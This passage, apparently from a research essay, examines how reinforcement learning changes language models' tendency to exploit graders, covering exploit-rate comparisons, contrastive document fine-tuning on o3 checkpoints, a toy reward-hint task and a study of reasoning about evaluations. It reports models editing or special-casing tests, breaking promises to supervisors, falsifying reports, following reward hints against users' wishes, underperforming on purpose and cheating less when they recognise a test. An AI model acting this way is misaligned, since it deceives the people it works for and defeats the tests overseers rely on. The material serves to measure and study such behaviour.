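| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models available cheat least, though they surely know how to exploit their graders, so skill alone doesn't produce a high rate. A new model won't necessarily have a low rate, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen also dates from November and its rate isn't low.

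Low cheating rates in tests may make the newest models look more honest than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a late checkpoint is better at recognising tests and cheats less when it does, matching checkpoints on coding skill will not remove this difference in test recognition, and the comparison will understate the late checkpoint's propensity to cheat.

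### Raising skill without rewarding exploits

The models above differ in many ways. A developer can test the role of skill more directly with a control like the one in *Steering RL Training*, by using RL to train a copy of the early checkpoint on similar tasks whose grader it can't exploit. If the copy's skill rises but its exploit rate doesn't, greater skill alone was not enough to cause exploiting in that model.

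*It's Just a Small Weapon* includes such a control. The researchers used two of their constitution-trained copies of GPT-OSS 20B. One had learned rules that bind it simply because the constitution assigns them, and the other had learned the same rules with a justification based on American interests. For the control, each model trained for 50 steps on fixing software bugs, and the researchers restored the original tests before grading, so editing them earned no reward. Other copies trained for 50 steps in programming environments with exploitable graders. All of them then took *ImpossibleBench* tests under its strictest instructions.

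| Exploit rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks | After ordinary coding RL | After RL that rewarded exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Model with assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Model with justified rules | 6.4% | 13% |

On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, ordinary coding RL left both models exploiting less than before it.

The result for the model with assigned rules is striking: it exploited only one of 204 tasks (0.5 percent). The result for the other model is weaker. Its exploits rose to 13 tasks (6.4 percent) after ordinary RL, and RL that rewarded exploits only about doubled that number, to 13 percent. The control consists of a single training run per model, and the researchers report that repeated runs of the exploit-rewarding RL varied so much that they could not tell the two models apart. The same variation could easily explain the gap between 6.4 and 13 percent.

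The larger problem is that nobody has shown that the control raised skill. The researchers report scores on the original, solvable versions of the tasks before RL and after the exploit-rewarding RL, but not after the ordinary coding RL. Training on software repairs should help with SWE-bench, which consists of similar repairs, but 50 steps is a short run. If the models learned little, a flat exploit rate is no evidence about how skill affects exploiting. The models also have no asked rate, so their skill at exploiting is unknown too.

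Ordinary RL may also change propensity. A model gained nothing by editing the tests during the control, so the training could have taught it that doing so is a waste of effort. If skill rose while readiness to edit tests fell, the exploit rate could stay flat or drop, even though greater skill alone would have raised it. Ordinary coding RL can evidently change more than skill, even when nobody has deliberately made the tasks exploitable. It made the model with assigned rules exploit more on the low-skill tasks of *School of Reward Hacks*, and both models lied somewhat more often on a test of honesty.

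Measuring the asked and unasked rates before and after the control would settle most of this.

| Asked rate after ordinary RL | Unasked rate after ordinary RL | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays flat | Greater skill was not sufficient, unless propensity fell enough to cancel it |
| Rises | Rises in proportion | Greater skill can explain the rise |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The control did not raise skill at exploiting, so it tests nothing |
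| Stays flat | Rises | Ordinary RL changed propensity or noticing |

The exploit-rewarding RL provides some evidence in the other direction. It raised the exploit rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks but lowered the share of the original SWE-bench tasks that the models could solve, so better general programming can't explain the rise. The models may still have become better at the exploits themselves, since they had practised them, and may have needed them more.

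*From Rebound to Remedy* offers a different kind of check, based on the model's internal activity. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and found the direction in the model's activity that best separated the two. They then measured how strongly the activity pointed in that direction during training. This measure rose along with the exploit rate when the models could overwrite their tests, but stayed flat when they trained on the same problems without that access. Practice at programming therefore did not raise the measure in these two small models, which fits the view that rewarded exploits matter more than practice. However, the measure is only correlated with exploiting, and a model could get better at exploits without any change in it.

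## Contrasts within one checkpoint that hold skill fixed

A within-checkpoint contrast compares a checkpoint with itself, so it depends less on a good measure of skill than capability matching does. The evaluator gives the checkpoint two versions of a task that need the same skill but reward opposite actions, and measures how far its behaviour shifts with the reward. If the shift is larger for a late checkpoint than for an early one, training has probably made the model more responsive to its grader. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar subtraction when they compared how models treated hostile and friendly customers.

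### Which effects of skill cancel

Suppose a model can build a list in Python with either a for-loop or a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line. The grader rewards comprehensions in one version of the task and loops in the other. The model notices what the grader rewards in a fraction n of runs, and goes along with it in a fraction c of those. In all other runs it writes a comprehension with probability h, out of habit. Its rates of writing comprehensions are

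rate when comprehensions are rewarded = nc + (1 − nc)h

rate when loops are rewarded = (1 − nc)h

The difference between them is n × c, so the habit drops out. These invented checkpoints show what that means for a comparison:

| Checkpoint | Habit (h) | Notices (n) | Follows (c) | Rate when comprehensions are rewarded | Rate when loops are rewarded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 37% | 27% | 10 points |
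| Late, with a new habit | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 73% | 63% | 10 points |
| Late, notices more | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 44% | 24% | 20 points |
| Late, follows more | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% | 24% | 20 points |

A new habit greatly changes both rates but does not change the gap between them. Accidental exploits also leave the gap unchanged if they are equally common in both versions. But the last two checkpoints have identical rates, even though one only got better at noticing and the other only became more willing to follow the grader.

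Differences in skill at carrying out the action don't cancel either. Suppose two checkpoints each attempt an exploit in 30 percent of runs when it is rewarded and never when it isn't. If the early checkpoint completes 20 percent of its attempts and the late one 80 percent, the difference in completed exploits between the two conditions is 6 points for the early checkpoint and 24 for the late one. The contrast therefore holds skill fixed only when the rewarded actions are easy for every checkpoint and the reward is equally easy for each to notice.

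### Training two copies on opposite documents

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built their contrast from actions that any coding model can perform. They wanted to change what a model believed about its grader, but a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt mentioned the grader. They instead used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method other researchers had used to teach models about exploits, and called their version Contrastive SDF.

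They trained two copies of the same checkpoint. One learned from documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops, and the other from documents with the preferences reversed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap for a feature f, such as comprehensions, as

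grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Early trials gave the model only one party's preference, which it could follow for another party's sake. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership wrote comprehensions after learning that EU law favoured them, because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model could follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Putting the two parties' preferences in conflict rules out that explanation.

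The researchers used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership, the users of coding assistants, or an invented EU regulation that they expected to carry little weight. Each side of a conflict had 4,600 documents, totalling about 10 million tokens. Unlike Hu and colleagues' documents about Claude, these described only each side's preferences, not how an AI model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

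### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 on capabilities, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, parties and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap against all three opponents rose from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero and changed much less.

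The estimated probability that the average gap had grown was almost 100 percent for each of the three pairings with the grader, and between 62 and 98 percent for the other three. Results were less consistent across individual sets of tasks: the rise was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17 percent. These figures account for chance variation in the test runs but not in the fine-tuning, which the researchers did once per condition. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the final rates were within 4 points of each other, but the five document sets shared over 80 percent of their contents.

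Few people care which quotation marks a model uses, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed an editing tool to complete some code, and could get permission to use it only by promising a supervisor that it never would. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing by any means and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
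|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Breaking the promise takes one tool call, and the early checkpoint made that call often enough to show that it could. A difference in skill at this action is therefore a poor explanation for the larger gap. The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. An evaluator who tested only that condition would have concluded that RL made the model more trustworthy.

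The same pattern appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify reports to a regulator. The documents for both tests described situations much like the tests, so the models may have learned what gets rewarded in such situations more than a general fact about graders. But that would apply to both checkpoints, and only the late one changed its behaviour much.

### Checking the method on models trained to exploit

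A grader gap is useful only if it is larger in models that favour their graders. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party that the copy had learned to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers plausibly attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards graders, but the method did not fully pass this check.

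A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained by RL on coding tasks where the models could edit the tests. For comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to exploit. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 points in the trained version. Redwood had separately observed that the gpt-oss model learned to exploit more strongly than the Kimi model.

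Preferring a comprehension to a loop is not an exploit, and the documents never mentioned the exploits these models had practised. RL that rewarded exploits therefore seems to have made gpt-oss, at least, more responsive to graders in general. Kimi's small rise suggests that a model can learn to exploit its tests with a much smaller increase in this responsiveness. A small grader gap doesn't rule out a propensity to exploit, because a model that skips difficult tests purely out of habit could have a high exploit rate and no gap.

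The document training may also have changed the exploiting behavior itself. After this training, the gpt-oss model that had learned to edit tests edited them in only 2 percent of runs, the same rate as the original model. It still passed an impossible test in 39 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the original, mostly by writing special cases into its solution.

### Whether later checkpoints use the documents better

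The grader gap depends on noticing as well as following. In Contrastive SDF, noticing means remembering the documents while working on something else, so a late checkpoint that is better at this could have a larger gap without being any more willing to side with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the late checkpoint recalled the documents better. When they asked directly what the grader preferred, all four checkpoints answered correctly almost every time. But during the coding tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often without being asked. On ten of the task sets, among the responses with the longest reasoning, about 1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses mentioned a preference from the documents, compared with 11 percent of the late checkpoint's. On most of these ten, the late checkpoint also matched preferences to the right party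 more often. In a test about verifying financial records, for example, the share of correct mentions rose from 75 to 95 percent.

Better memory alone could widen the grader gap and leave the gaps between the other parties flat. Suppose a model remembers the documents in 25 percent of runs early in training and 50 percent later. When it remembers them, it favours the grader over the leadership by 40 points and treats users and leadership alike. When it doesn't, it treats all three alike. Its grader gap then doubles from 10 to 20 points, while its gap between users and leadership stays at zero. The flat gaps are evidence against a general shift in whom the model obeys, but they don't control for better memory.

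The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The probability that the grader gap still grew was at least 99.7 percent for each opponent. This evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten sets of tasks. The filter also selected runs by something that RL had changed, an error that Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated with political experiments.

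The documents gave equal space to the grader and the leadership, but on the four sets of tasks where the researchers counted mentions of each, the checkpoints' reasoning was almost entirely about the grader. Better memory alone should have increased recall of the leadership's wishes as well. At least part of the increase in recall therefore probably comes from a growing tendency to focus on graders, which is closer to propensity than to skill.

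Longer reasoning doesn't account for the late checkpoint's larger gap, because the gap was larger even among responses of similar length. The choice of scale didn't create the rise in the o3 run either, because the rise also appeared in percentage points. Scale was a possible explanation because the main results are in log-odds, which stretch differences near 0 and 100 percent. In the invented example above, raising the early checkpoint's habit from 0.3 to 0.95 leaves the gap at 10 points but nearly triples it in log-odds, from 0.46 to 1.28.

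Fine-tuning on documents can unintentionally change what a model believes about its own skill, and the contrast then no longer holds skill fixed. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too well. The model sometimes concluded that developers had already removed them, and it underperformed because it thought it was no longer capable enough.

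The result that most challenges the method comes from a simpler version of it, in which Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints favored the grader's preferences, but the late one did not consistently do so more than the early one. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps in two of the three places where they put the statement. Five other prompt-based tests also gave no consistent order between the checkpoints.

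The researchers think that the late checkpoint spent more of its reasoning on what the evaluator wanted, which obscured its response to the stated preference. They also found that it was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap whatever its attitude to graders. Both explanations are reasonable. But they distrust the prompt version partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise, and that expectation isn't evidence that it rose. The document version has better controls, but the rise depends on how the model learns what the grader wants.

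### A reward hint in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler contrast. The model has to output a number. The user asks for an even one, but a field in the prompt indicates a reward for an odd one. The paper measures how often each of three models followed the hint: an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities-focused RL, and the o3 that OpenAI released.

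Following the hint takes almost no skill, since any of these models can write 3 instead of 4. The late checkpoint followed it most often, even when the instructions were reworded. Because the hint is so conspicuous, the model might have treated it as something it was meant to use. Renaming the field tested this explanation. The model didn't follow the hint when the name suggested something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", but followed it increasingly often over training when the name was "score" or "grade". The number and the skill needed to write it were the same in each case, so the model was responding to what the field meant.

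Misunderstanding is also an incomplete explanation. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also did so when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, in some cases after concluding that the warning was a bluff. Still, the prompt is odd, and the authors acknowledge that the results partly reflect how each checkpoint interprets it.

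In a harder version, the hint was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. This is poor evidence about propensity, because a checkpoint that can't decode the hint can't follow it. A fair comparison would use only hints that both checkpoints can decode when asked.

The released o3 followed the plain hint less often than the late RL checkpoint, evidently because it had since gone through safety training. In the discussion below the post, one author bets that much of o3's restraint comes from recognising the prompt as an alignment test, but had not yet run the experiment to check. If the author is right, comparing the early checkpoint with the released model would understate how much RL had changed the model's behaviour.

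### Reasoning about graders when nothing is gained in skill

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines how the same o3 run changed the model's written reasoning. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as wondering which hidden tests will run on the code. Metagaming increased during RL in both alignment and capability tests.

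A model that reasons for longer will mention more of everything, including graders. But in the test that tempts the model to falsify reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

In another test, which comes close to a within-checkpoint contrast, the model answers questions after learning that it is in an evaluation. In one version, scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. In the other, scoring below the threshold will block deployment, so honest effort helps it get deployed. Reasoning about the evaluation increased substantially over training in the first version but not in the second. If the late checkpoint had only become better at thinking about evaluations, the increase should have appeared in both.

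Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared how well the model recognized evaluations when asked with how often it mentioned them unprompted. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Over the same period, it did not get significantly better at distinguishing real transcripts from evaluations when asked. They suggest that the model's propensity changed but its capability did not. This is the natural reading, although the two tasks differ in more than whether the model was asked.

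More reasoning about graders did not always change what the model did. In a test where the model can give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low throughout this part of the run. An exploit rate measured there would have shown little of the model's growing attention to how its work would be scored.

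The low rate also makes frequent rewards for exploits a less likely cause of the change. Thinking about what the tests check helps a model pass them honestly, so ordinary RL could strengthen the habit. Rare exploits could still have contributed, since Khalifa and colleagues' models learned from very low starting rates.

The document experiments, the toy environment and the metagaming study all concern o3's training, so they can't confirm one another the way results from three different models could. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that more recent RL runs have also increased metagaming, but they give no comparable measurements for those runs.

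### Why a model might follow its grader

A rise in the grader gap is evidence that propensity has changed, but not of why. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or pursue one because a low score could lead developers to retrain it and change something else it wants. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since a model with either motive does what it believes the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

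The toy environment's authors and readers disagree about which motive fits the late o3 checkpoint. One reader argues that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not reveal that aim for a trivial reward in a toy task. An author replies that this checkpoint had no safety training, so it had little reason to see getting caught as a problem. The author thinks nobody can currently tell which kind of motive the model had, partly because its reasoning contains so many interpretations of each task.

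*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers it more likely that current models value the score for itself than as a means to long-term goals, but acknowledges that all the Contrastive SDF results fit either motive. It proposes separating the two by changing whether a model believes that graders have any power over its long-term goals, rather than what it believes the grader wants. A model that values the score for itself should follow the grader in both cases, while one that uses the score as a means should stop when it believes the grader has no such power.
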